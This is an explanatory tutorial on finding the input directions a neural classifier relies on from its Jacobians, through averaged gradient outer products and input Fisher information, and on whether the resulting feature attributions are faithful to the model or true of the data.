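# Finding the input directions a neural classifier depends on from its Jacobians, and testing whether the attributions are faithful

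## What a Jacobian says about a classifier's decision

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the measurements in a medical record, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal weights, which do not directly show what a decision depends on. One way to find out is to change the input slightly and see how the output changes. Because a network consists of operations that have derivatives almost everywhere, calculus can be used to compute the effects of small changes to every input number at once. The resulting table of derivatives is called the Jacobian. It can be used to work out which patterns of change in the input the network responds to and, with more assumptions, how much each input number mattered to a particular decision.

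### From scores to derivatives

The last layer of a classifier with c classes produces c scores, called logits, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, z_c into probabilities pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and the decision changes when the margin reaches zero.

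For example, suppose a toy classifier has two inputs, a and b, and two classes with logits z₁ = 2a + b and z₂ = −a, so that z₁ − z₂ = 3a + b. At a = 0.1 and b = 2, the logits are 2.2 and −0.1, their difference is 2.3, and the softmax gives the first class a probability of about 0.91.

A partial derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one input moves and the others stay fixed. The gradient of an output is the list of its partial derivatives, so the gradient of 3a + b is (3, 1). Stacking the gradients of several outputs gives the Jacobian J. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses the usual layout, with one row per output and one column per input. The toy classifier's Jacobian has the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 0), and subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 1) again.

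This toy is linear, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere. A real network's Jacobian changes from input to input, and each one describes the network only near its own input. For a small step v from an input x, the output at x + v is approximately the output at x plus Jv, where J is the Jacobian at x. *Neural Expansion* (2026), a study of how trained networks generalise, measured how small the step has to be for a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The linear prediction for the last hidden layer stayed close to the true direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.95) for a distance of about 0.4 where the network was most sensitive and about 1.2 where it was least sensitive. By comparison, two images in that input space can be as much as 56 apart.

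### Directions

A direction v is a vector of length 1 in input space, generally a weighted mix of coordinates. The directional derivative along v is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves along v. It equals Jv, where J is the Jacobian. A partial derivative is the special case in which v points along one coordinate axis, as *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes.

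For the toy's logit difference, the derivative along the direction (3, 1)/√10 is √10, about 3.16, which is larger than the derivative along either input alone. The derivative along the perpendicular direction (1, −3)/√10 is zero, so raising a by 1 and lowering b by 3 leaves the difference at 2.3. Moving directly against the first direction changes the decision after 2.3/3.16, or about 0.73 units, but moving any distance along the second leaves the decision unchanged.

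*Neural Expansion* proves a version of this for nonlinear networks. The distance along v to a change of class is at least the margin minus an allowance for nonlinearity, all divided by the size of Jv. In its MNIST experiment, with 50 correctly classified digits and a search limit of 20, that distance averaged about 7 after one pass through the training data and about 11.5 after fifty. The average rose because the distance grew in directions where the network responded weakly, though it shrank in the most sensitive directions.

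Computing the eigenvectors of JᵀJ finds the steepest direction without trying every one. The squared length of Jv equals vᵀJᵀJv, and JᵀJ is symmetric, meaning that it equals its own transpose. A symmetric matrix with d rows has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions the matrix only scales, and the scaling factor for each is its eigenvalue. For JᵀJ, each eigenvalue is the squared size of the output's response to a unit step along its eigenvector, so the output responds most strongly along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For the single gradient (3, 1), JᵀJ has rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). Its eigenvalues are 10 and 0, and its eigenvectors are the two directions just tried.

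The leading direction can differ between inputs. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026) shows this for a classifier that tells the digits 1 and 7 apart. It uses a related matrix, the Fisher information, over a compressed code for the images. Where the classifier was slightly unsure, moving along the leading eigenvector changed the digit's angle. Across most of the region of sevens, shortening the top stroke did more to push the output towards a 1.

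The claim that a network "uses only a few directions" is close to trivial at a single input. A classifier with ten classes has a Jacobian with ten rows, so its logits can respond to at most ten independent directions there, even if the input is a small colour photograph of 3,072 numbers. *Neural Expansion* reports the less obvious result that, in a network trained on such photographs, the Jacobian of the last hidden layer typically has only 10 to 15 sizeable singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ). However, the detailed measurements it documents are for MNIST, and this count also applies to one input at a time. Each photograph might have its own dozen directions, and together these might span the input space.

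### Functions of a few directions

The stronger hypothesis is that the classifier depends on the same few directions for every input. Statisticians write this as a multi-index model, f(x) = h(Ux), where x has d coordinates, U is a matrix whose r rows are perpendicular directions, and h is any function of the r numbers in Ux. The model is useful when r is much smaller than d, the case that Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) study in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*. When r = 1, it is called a single-index model, and f(x) depends only on one weighted sum of the coordinates.

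The function h can be arbitrarily irregular. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) applies the definition to classifiers whose output is +1 or −1, and requires that replacing an input by its projection onto the subspace never changes the output. For example, if a classifier outputs +1 when the input lies on a given side of each of two flat boundaries and −1 otherwise, two directions are enough to describe it, however many coordinates the input has.

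If a function depends on the input only through two directions, it also depends on the input only through those two plus any third, so the definition fits many subspaces. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, therefore take the representation with the smallest r, which gives the relevant subspace.

Trivedi and Wang (2020) give a reason to look for relevant directions rather than relevant coordinates in *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct*. A function may vary along every coordinate, so that none can be dropped, and still depend on only a few directions. For example, a classifier might depend only on the overall brightness of a 28 × 28 image. Its one relevant direction gives each of the 784 pixels a weight of 1/28. Changing one pixel by a full unit moves the projection onto this direction by 1/28, about 0.036, while a step of the same length spread evenly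 over all the pixels moves it by 1, which is 28 times as much. Tested one at a time, all 784 pixels would seem negligible, even though their sum determines the decision. Zhu and colleagues measure this kind of spread with coherence, which is 1 when the subspace depends equally on all coordinates, as it does here, and grows as the subspace concentrates on a few.

Derivatives can be used to find such a subspace because of the chain rule. The gradient of h(Ux) is Uᵀ times the gradient of h, which is a weighted sum of the rows of U. The gradient therefore lies in the relevant subspace at every input. Gradients from enough different inputs will usually span the subspace, so the method averages their outer products over data. Real networks may not fit this model exactly. Trivedi and Wang point out that even without a clear-cut subspace, it is reasonable to expect a function to vary more in some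 directions than in others, and the same derivatives can rank those directions.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Directions describe the network's behaviour in general, but people who receive a decision more often ask about features, the individual inputs. A feature attribution gives each feature one score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it as a vector that distributes credit for an output among the inputs. The question "How much did this feature matter?" has at least two meanings, and the toy classifier is enough to show the difference.

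Sensitivity is how much the output changes for a small change in a feature. The gradient of 3a + b is (3, 1), so a ranks first by sensitivity. Contribution is how much of the output is due to a feature's actual value compared with a reference value. For a linear function and a reference of zero, it equals the gradient times the input. At a = 0.1 and b = 2, the contributions are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for a and 1 × 2 = 2 for b, so b ranks first. They add up to 2.3, the difference between the outputs at this input and at the reference.

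| Feature | Value | Sensitivity | Contribution, reference (0, 0) | Contribution, reference (0, 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |

Both rankings are correct, but they have different uses. Adjusting a is the way to shift the decision with the smallest change, while b contributes more to the present score of 2.3. That contribution depends on the value b is compared with, as the last column shows. If b is 1.9 in a typical case, then b = 2 is barely unusual and a ranks first again, although neither the network nor the input has changed.

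*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows the same reversal with money. One investment returns 1.05 times the sum put in and another returns 10 times, so an extra dollar earns more in the second. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution, which is slightly confusing because other authors use "global" for statements about a whole dataset. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the same terms and recommends comparing the two kinds of method separately. Units are perhaps the quickest way to tell them apart. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable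 artificial intelligence methods* (2022), on networks in geoscience, notes that sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while contribution has units of output.

Gradient times input is not a reliable measure of contribution when the function is nonlinear. The geoscience paper uses the example sin(X₁) + cos(X₂). When both inputs are zero, the output is 1, all from the cosine term. But the gradient is (1, 0), which favours X₁, and gradient times input is zero for both. A function can also rise and then level off, so that its gradient is zero even though the input's value produced the rise. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) addresses this with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the reference to the input.

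### Faithful to the model, true of the data

An attribution is faithful to the model if it correctly describes what the network's output depends on. It can be faithful without being true of the data, which requires correctly describing which features carry information about the label. Suppose inputs a and b were identical in every training example, and the network happened to learn 3a. The gradient (3, 0) is then faithful to the model but misleading about the data, because b predicts the label just as well as a.

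The distinction goes back to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which compares two versions of Shapley values. Shapley values divide a prediction among features by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. One version breaks the correlations between features when it varies them, and the other preserves them. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from a health survey of 25,535 people, without using body mass index as an input. The first version gave body mass index no credit, while the second gave it some because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference.

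Which ranking is better depends on what it is for. Chen and colleagues set each loan applicant's top-ranked features to their average values in a model of loan defaults. This lowered the predicted risk far more when the ranking ignored correlations between features, so that is the ranking a rejected applicant needs. They also simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model. The ranking that respected correlations recovered more of the 40, since a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and neglect the others. The experiments show that the two purposes can require different rankings, but they used linear models and an artificial drug response, so they don't show how much the rankings differ in a deep network. The two rankings agree when features are independent.

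Derivatives are faithful to the model rather than the data. They describe the function that training produced, which may not spread its weight over all the informative features. In the gene experiment, a different training penalty that shares weight among correlated genes also helped the model-faithful scores find more of the true genes. By contrast, *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance from data and predictions without any access to the model, so it can only aim to be faithful to the data.

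An explanation that looks sensible to a person may meet neither standard. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations that match their expectations over methods that may reflect the network more closely. Sarpong and Commey point out that a heatmap can cover exactly the object a human annotator outlined while the network relies on the background. Their survey also describes guided backpropagation, a method that alters the derivative calculation to produce crisp images. These images stay much the same when researchers replace the network's weights with random values, and the method also fails a test in which they train the network on shuffled labels. Its images can therefore hardly be evidence about what the network learned or about the labels.

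### The procedure in outline

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies the central steps to a 256-number internal summary of particle events, averaging across 8,000 events. The full sequence for a classifier follows.

1. Choose the output to differentiate, for instance the difference between two logits.
2. Compute its Jacobian at many inputs by automatic differentiation, and check some entries against small finite changes.
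3. Average JᵀJ over those inputs.
4. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and keep the directions that reappear on a second sample.
5. Turn the derivatives into feature scores, stating whether they measure sensitivity or contribution.
6. Test whether the scores are faithful to the model, and separately whether they are true of the data.

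## Choosing which output to differentiate and in which units

A classifier has several outputs one can differentiate, and their gradients differ. For the toy classifier with logits z₁ = 2a + b and z₂ = −a, at a = 0.1 and b = 2, the first logit has the gradient (2, 1) and the difference z₁ − z₂ has the gradient (3, 1). The first class's probability, 0.91, has the gradient (0.25, 0.08), and the logarithm of that probability has the gradient (0.27, 0.09). The last three gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. Length matters when averaging gradients over many inputs, because longer gradients count for more.

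### What the softmax does to a gradient

Let S be the denominator of the softmax, so that pₖ = exp(zₖ)/S. Raising zₖ increases both the numerator and S, and the quotient rule gives the derivative pₖ − pₖ². Raising another logit zᵢ increases only S, which gives −pₖpᵢ. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, combine the two cases as pₖ(δₖᵢ − pᵢ), where δₖᵢ is 1 if k = i and 0 otherwise. Let p be the column of probabilities, and diag(p) the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The chain rule then links the Jacobian of the probabilities, J_p, to the Jacobian of the logits, J_z:

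J_p = (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J_z

With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. Dividing by p gives the gradient of log p, whose factor is 1 − p. The outer product JᵀJ multiplies pairs of derivatives, so it squares these factors.

| Output | Factor at p = 0.5 | Factor at p = 0.99 | Weight of the first point relative to the second, after squaring |
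|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.0099 | about 640 |
| Log-probability | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2,500 |

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 inputs have p = 0.99, that the other ten have p = 0.5, and that the logit difference is equally steep at all of them. The ten borderline inputs supply 87% of the average squared gradient of the probability, but only 1% of the average squared gradient of the logit difference. The probability average is suitable for studying borderline decisions, such as which features tip close loan applications. It is a poor guide to how the network recognises clear cases, because they contribute little to it.

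The weighting also depends on how confident the network is, so two networks that make identical decisions can give quite different averages. For example, halving every logit leaves every predicted class unchanged but lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.91 and the ratio of 640 to about 9.

Trivedi and Wang define their expected Jacobian outer product on class probabilities. They estimate these by a weighted vote among nearby training examples and pass the votes through a softmax before differentiating. The votes lie between 0 and 1, so with two classes the softmax output p never exceeds 0.73, and the factor p(1 − p) by which the softmax scales the derivatives stays between 0.20 and 0.25. The votes stop changing with the input where all the neighbours share a label, but the softmax adds almost no further saturation. A neural network's logits range much more widely, so the choice between logits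 and probabilities matters more for a network than it did in their experiments.

Saturation distorts contributions as well as sensitivities. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje consider a two-class probability whose logit is x₁ + x₂, with a reference of zero for both inputs. When x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ receives the whole increase of 0.5. When both inputs are 100, each receives 0.25, although x₁ now adds twice as much to the logit. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute contributions to the logit rather than the probability.

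### Whether rival classes belong in the explanation

Another reason to prefer logits is that a class's probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early work on gradient heatmaps, generated images typical of a class by raising that class's logit rather than its probability.

But a classification is a choice among classes, and a single logit leaves the rivals out. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) found that logit heatmaps for similar classes, such as dog breeds or subspecies of elephant, look nearly the same, while the probability heatmaps differ. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, give the reason. The gradient of a target class's probability pₜ is

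∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) (∇zₜ − Σ αₛ∇zₛ)

where the sum runs over the other classes and αₛ = pₛ/(1 − pₜ) is class s's share of the remaining probability. Evidence that supports the target and its closest rival equally largely cancels. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a matching formula for Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to combine a convolutional network's late feature maps into a heatmap.

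The gradient of the log-probability has the same bracket with a different factor in front, so at a single input the two outputs give the same pattern. Lerma and Lucas saw barely any difference between them in a Grad-CAM example. They did see a difference with a variant that sums gradients along a path of inputs, where the factor changes from step to step.

Wang and Wang tested the contrast on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and nine networks by nudging each image along the signs of a gradient. Following the target's logit gradient raised the logit without a matching gain in probability or accuracy, while following the weighted contrast raised both probability and accuracy. This result is close to guaranteed, since following a function's gradient raises its value.

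Their blurring test is more informative. They used bird photographs in which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1, and blurred everything except the regions that a Grad-CAM heatmap marked in that species' favour. This raised the second species' share of the top two species' combined probability from 0.290 to 0.406 with the logit heatmap and to 0.776 with the probability heatmap. Keeping only the regions that the logit heatmap marked *against* the second species gave 0.418, so that heatmap's signs did not help tell the two species apart.

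Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test with their own code. The starting value of 0.288 rose to 0.461 with the logit heatmap and to 0.759 with the probability heatmap. The logit heatmap's unfavourable regions gave 0.402 this time, so its signs carried some information, though much less than the probability heatmap's. They could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps.

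*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods localise better when applied to logits, though their scores on its other measures fluctuated between the two outputs. Wang and Wang also report better localisation from logits. Better localisation helps someone find the bird in a picture, but it is weak evidence about why the network preferred one species to another.

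The difference between two logits specifies which class the first is compared with and does not saturate, so it is a good default when the question concerns two classes. However, it leaves out every other class. In one of Wang and Wang's photographs, the bird's head supported the most likely species but supported the third most likely even more, which could not be seen by comparing only the top two.

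### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection to differentiating single logits. Adding any function g(x) of the input to every logit leaves the differences between logits, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged at every input, but it adds ∇g to every logit's gradient.

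In the toy classifier, adding 5b to both logits gives 2a + 6b and −a + 5b. The first logit's gradient changes from (2, 1) to (2, 6), so it is now larger for b than for a, but the difference between the logits is still 3a + b. Since g is arbitrary, a single logit can have any gradient without affecting a prediction. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) demonstrated this on a standard image network, whose logit heatmaps moved to an irrelevant part of the picture while its probability heatmaps did not move.

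Training does not determine what g should be. The derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to zₖ is pₖ − tₖ, where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so adding the same constant to every logit does not change the loss.

In an ordinary network, the common shift is probably small unless someone adds it. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the last layer's weight vectors, one per class, also sum to zero, so the average of these vectors keeps its random starting value, or shrinks if training penalises large weights. This fits an observation by Wang and Wang, who subtracted the average heatmap of the other classes from the target class's heatmap, which hardly changed.

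Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients usually look sensible even though they can be arbitrary. They treat exp(zₖ(x)) as an unnormalised joint density over inputs and classes. Bayes' rule then gives the ordinary softmax, and, if all classes are equally common, ∇zₖ is the direction that makes the input more typical of class k. Adding g to every logit changes which inputs count as typical, but not how the network classifies them. They hypothesise that logit gradients look sensible when this implicit density resembles the data distribution.

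To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One training penalty moved the implicit density closer to the data distribution, another moved it further away, and a third discouraged large gradients. They then generated images by gradient ascent on each network's logits and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

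| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Density pulled towards the data | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Long gradients discouraged | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They also ranked pixels by each network's gradients, replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value, and measured the remaining accuracy. The network whose density was pushed away from the data did worst, although it was more accurate on intact images than the network whose density was pulled towards the data.

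Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of gradients to choose pixels for the ordinary network alone. Gradients from the second and fourth networks in the table preserved its accuracy better than its own gradients did. This suggests that the other networks' rankings succeed by marking where the objects are, which makes them closer to an accurate description of the data than a faithful account of the model. The experiments do not isolate the density as the cause, because the penalties also change how smooth the network is, and the best generated images came from the penalty that did not target the density. Srinivas and Fleuret still advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, and the shift argument does not depend on how the experiments are explained.

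Differentiating an output that depends only on logit differences removes the ambiguity. Such outputs include probabilities, log-probabilities and centred logits, which are the logits minus their mean over classes. In the toy classifier, the logit gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 0) have mean (0.5, 0.5), so centring gives (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). Adding 5b changes the gradients to (2, 6) and (−1, 5) and their mean to (0.5, 5.5), so centring gives the same two vectors. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proposed centring the weights that feed a softmax, and Shrikumar and colleagues apply centring to contributions.

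### Input Fisher information

Centring gives every pair of classes equal weight. With c classes, the outer product of the centred Jacobian equals 1/c times the sum, over all pairs of classes, of the outer product of the gradient of each pair's logit difference. With 1,000 classes, nearly all of these pairs are irrelevant to any one photograph.

The input Fisher information weights each pair by the product of its two probabilities instead. To compute it, take the gradient of log pₖ for each class, form its outer product with itself, and average over the classes with weights pₖ. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) shows that the gradient of log pₖ is ∇zₖ minus the probability-weighted mean of all the logit gradients. The average is therefore the covariance of the logit gradients under the predicted probabilities, as *Measuring Model Robustness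 via Fisher Information* (2026) puts it. In matrix form:

F = J_zᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J_z

Shifting all logits by the same amount changes every gradient and their mean by the same vector, so F stays the same. The middle matrix is the softmax derivative again, and *Beyond Softmax* (2025) proves that it is also the Fisher information of the class probabilities with respect to the logits. It appears once in F and twice in J_pᵀJ_p. With two classes, F is p(1 − p) times the outer product of the gradient of the logit difference with itself. A point on the decision boundary therefore gets about 25 times the weight of a point at p = 0.99, compared with about 640 times under J_pᵀJ_p.

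For a small step v, ½vᵀFv approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the step, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Directions in which F is zero leave the predictions locally unchanged. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes this property for a language model's hidden layers.

Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, apply F to medical scans. For a chest X-ray of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, F has about a trillion entries, so they avoid building it by factoring it as F = BBᵀ, where column k of B is the gradient of log pₖ times the square root of pₖ. The small matrix BᵀB, with one row per class, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as F, at most c − 1 of them. They then split each image into its projection onto the leading eigenvectors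 of F and the remainder.

They used two standard architectures, VGG16 and ResNet18, on three tasks, with ten training runs each:

- finding enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where precision and recall were between 0.77 and 0.80;
- telling normal retinas from two kinds of disease, where both were 0.98;
- detecting artificial spots in simulated brain scans, where both were 0.96 or 0.97.

The main test replaced 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels with random noise. It measured the ratio of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, after noise in the least sensitive pixels to the score after noise in the most sensitive ones. This ratio was higher for the Fisher method than for all six other methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP, on every task and architecture. A second test perturbed each image to increase the classifier's error. On the X-rays and retinas, the sensitive components before and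 after this change were almost uncorrelated.

The comparison has two limitations. In the two tasks with only two classes, F has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and the projection ranks pixels exactly as the absolute gradient of the logit difference does. The six competing methods did not include that gradient, so those tasks cannot show that the Fisher matrix adds anything to it. The Fisher method also selected its least sensitive pixels from the remainder image, while the other methods selected theirs from the bottom of a single ranking.

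Sengupta and Anastasio limit their claims to local sensitivity. They do not infer that the marked regions are medically relevant or caused the decision, and they do not treat the low correlation in the second test as evidence of faithfulness. The two architectures performed about equally well on the X-rays, yet VGG16's sensitive regions lay closer to the border of the heart. Sengupta and Anastasio decline to conclude from this that VGG16 relies on better features.

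### How units change the answer

None of these choices of output removes the dependence on the units of the input. Suppose that someone replaces the input x by x′ = Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and adjusts the network so that it computes the same function. The new gradient is A⁻ᵀ times the old one, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. An outer product G, or an average of such products, becomes

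G′ = A⁻ᵀ G A⁻¹

In the toy classifier, measuring b in units ten times larger lowers its value from 2 to 0.2 but leaves the classifier's decision the same in every case. The gradient of the logit difference changes from (3, 1) to (3, 10), and the rows of G change from (9, 3) and (3, 1) to (9, 30) and (30, 100). In the leading eigenvector, a's share of the squared length falls from 90% to 8%, so the eigenvector changes from mostly a to mostly b.

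Changing the units leaves some results the same. The contribution of b is still 10 × 0.2 = 2, because the value shrinks and the gradient grows by the same factor. The number of non-zero eigenvalues and the effect of any particular physical change in the input also stay the same. But the new units change which steps count as equally long, and the leading eigenvector depends on that. Sengupta and Anastasio treat equal changes in any two pixels as equally long, which is reasonable because all pixels share one brightness scale. A medical record that lists age in years and blood pressure in millimetres of mercury has no such common scale.

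The usual remedy is to standardise the features by dividing each one by its standard deviation. Each derivative then gives the response to a change of one standard deviation. If a has a standard deviation of 0.5 and b of 3, the gradient (3, 1) becomes (1.5, 3), and the result would be the same if the features had started in other units. This assumes that one standard deviation is a comparable step for every feature, which is doubtful for rare yes-or-no features. A condition that 1% of patients have, coded as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the standardised derivative gives the response to a change of 0.1, although the feature can only change by 1. The scores also depend on the sample, so the same network gets different scores in a hospital whose patients vary more in age.

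Whitening also removes correlations. It sets A = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, so the transformed data have a variance of 1 in every direction. The outer product becomes Σ^(1/2) G Σ^(1/2), and its eigenvalues stay the same under any invertible linear change of the original coordinates, including a change of units.

For example, suppose a and b each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The gradient (3, 1) has a component of 2.83 along the direction in which a and b rise together, and 1.41 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The data have variances of 1.9 and 0.1 along these directions, so whitening changes the components to 3.90 and 0.45, which raises their ratio from two to almost nine.

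Whitening assumes that the covariance matrix adequately describes how features vary together, which it may not do if their relationship is curved or the data form separate clusters. It also requires enough data to estimate the smallest variances, because converting a whitened direction back into weights on the original features means dividing by the square roots of the variances. Whitening shrinks the network's response along directions in which the data hardly vary. This suits questions about typical inputs, but the original scale is better for finding small, unusual changes that flip a decision.

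## Averaging Jacobians over data into one matrix

After choosing an output and units, one can compute a Jacobian J at every input. Since the strongest direction can differ from input to input, the next step is to average JᵀJ over the inputs, which gives one matrix for the whole dataset:

M = E[JᵀJ]

In M = E[JᵀJ], E denotes the average over the distribution of inputs. With a single output, J is a gradient written as a row, and M is the expected gradient outer product (EGOP). With several outputs, JᵀJ is the sum of the gradient outer products of the individual outputs, and M is the expected Jacobian outer product (EJOP). The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the same matrix computed from a fitted model on a finite sample.

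For any direction v, vᵀMv equals the average of ‖Jv‖², the squared rate at which the outputs change along v. It is therefore zero if the outputs never change along v.

### Why the range is the relevant subspace

The range of a matrix is the set of vectors that it can produce by multiplication. For a multi-index model f(x) = h(Ux), where U has r rows, the gradient of f is Uᵀ∇h. Its outer product is Uᵀ∇h∇hᵀU, and since U is the same at every input, it comes outside the average:

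E[∇f∇fᵀ] = Uᵀ E[∇h∇hᵀ] U

Multiplying any vector by M ends with a multiplication by Uᵀ, so the result is a weighted sum of the rows of U. The range of M therefore contains no irrelevant directions. It contains all the relevant ones if the r × r matrix in the middle, E[∇h∇hᵀ], is invertible, which is the non-degeneracy condition.

If that matrix is not invertible, the average of (w·∇h)² is zero for some direction w among the r coordinates of h. An average of squares is zero only if the squares are zero with probability one, so h does not respond to w anywhere in the data. If this implied that h does not depend on w at all, r − 1 directions would be enough and r would not be the smallest possible number.

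This conclusion requires an assumption about the data. *On Forward Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Categorical and Ordinal Responses* (Quach and Li, 2021) assumes that the projected inputs Ux fill a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the inputs instead form two separate clusters, and f is 0 throughout one and 1 throughout the other, the gradient is zero at every input. M is then zero, although f depends on the direction from one cluster to the other. Differentiating a confident classifier's probabilities comes close to this case, because they hardly change within each class. The logit difference usually keeps changing there, which is another reason to prefer it.

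*TrIM* (Baptista, O'Reilly and Xie, 2024) gives a different set of sufficient conditions: the inputs have a positive density throughout a cube, and the gradient is bounded and changes gradually from point to point. Many networks have kinks, where the gradient jumps. The range argument still holds for these networks because the function itself is continuous and the kinks have probability zero when the inputs have a density.

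For a classifier with several outputs, J = J_h U, where J_h is the Jacobian of h. The same steps give M = Uᵀ E[J_hᵀJ_h] U, so a direction is irrelevant only if no output changes along it.

### Why the mean Jacobian is not enough

Averaging J itself would be simpler, but responses of opposite sign cancel in the resulting mean Jacobian. Suppose a classifier takes two inputs, a and b, and a third that it ignores, all independent and standard normal. Its logit difference is z = 2ab, so it predicts the first class when a and b have the same sign.

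The gradient of z is (2b, 2a, 0). Since a and b are as often negative as positive, the mean gradient is (0, 0, 0), as if no input mattered. The outer product of the gradient with itself has the rows (4b², 4ab, 0), (4ab, 4a², 0) and (0, 0, 0). The averages of a² and b² are 1 and the average of ab is 0, so the average outer product is M = diag(4, 4, 0). Its range is the plane of a and b, which is the relevant subspace.

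M equals the outer product of the mean gradient with itself, plus the covariance matrix of the gradients. For z = 2ab, the mean gradient is zero, so M equals the covariance. For the linear logit difference 3a + b, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the covariance is zero and the mean gradient recovers the only relevant direction. Even when nothing cancels, the mean gradient is one vector per output, so for a single output it cannot span a plane. But it shows whether raising a feature tends to raise or lower the score, which M cannot, so it is worth computing both.

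A simulation by Quach and Li shows how much the cancellation can matter. They generated data with ten inputs and three classes, where the class depended on only two of the inputs. One class had clusters where these two inputs were both large and positive or both large and negative, another had clusters where their signs differed, and the third lay around zero. They measured the distance between the estimated and true planes on a scale where 0 means the planes match and 2 means they are perpendicular. Over 20 repetitions with 400 training points each, the mean distance was 1.90 for an existing method based on average derivatives and 0.34 for their own method, which averages outer products. The existing method differentiates probabilities and theirs differentiates logits, but the symmetry of the clusters is enough to explain the existing method's failure.

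### From average derivatives to active subspaces

Statisticians developed these methods for tables of inputs and noisy outputs, where the function connecting them is unknown. In 1989, Härdle and Stoker proposed estimating the function's average derivative, which is its mean gradient. In 1991, Ker-Chau Li proposed sliced inverse regression, which doesn't use derivatives. It sorts the data into slices by output, averages the inputs within each slice, and finds the directions along which these averages differ. This method also fails for z = 2ab, because (a, b) and (−a, −b) give the same output and cancel in the slice's average. In Quach and Li's simulation, its distance from the true plane was 1.96. In 2002, Xia, Tong, Li and Zhu estimated a gradient at every data point by fitting a linear function to the surrounding points, and then averaged the outer products of these gradients.

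Engineers arrived at the same matrix while studying simulations, whose gradients they can often compute directly. Constantine, Dow and Wang call the span of the matrix's leading eigenvectors the "active subspace" in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013), following a 2010 thesis by Russi. They prove that each eigenvalue is the mean squared derivative along its eigenvector. If the eigenvalues outside the active subspace are all zero, two inputs with the same projection onto it have the same output.

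Their introductory example is exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂). Standard sensitivity measures correctly rank x₁ above x₂, but this ranking doesn't show that the function depends only on one linear combination of the two. M has one non-zero eigenvalue here, and the gradient at any point gives its eigenvector. A trained network is closer to the engineers' case than to the statisticians' because it can be evaluated and differentiated anywhere.

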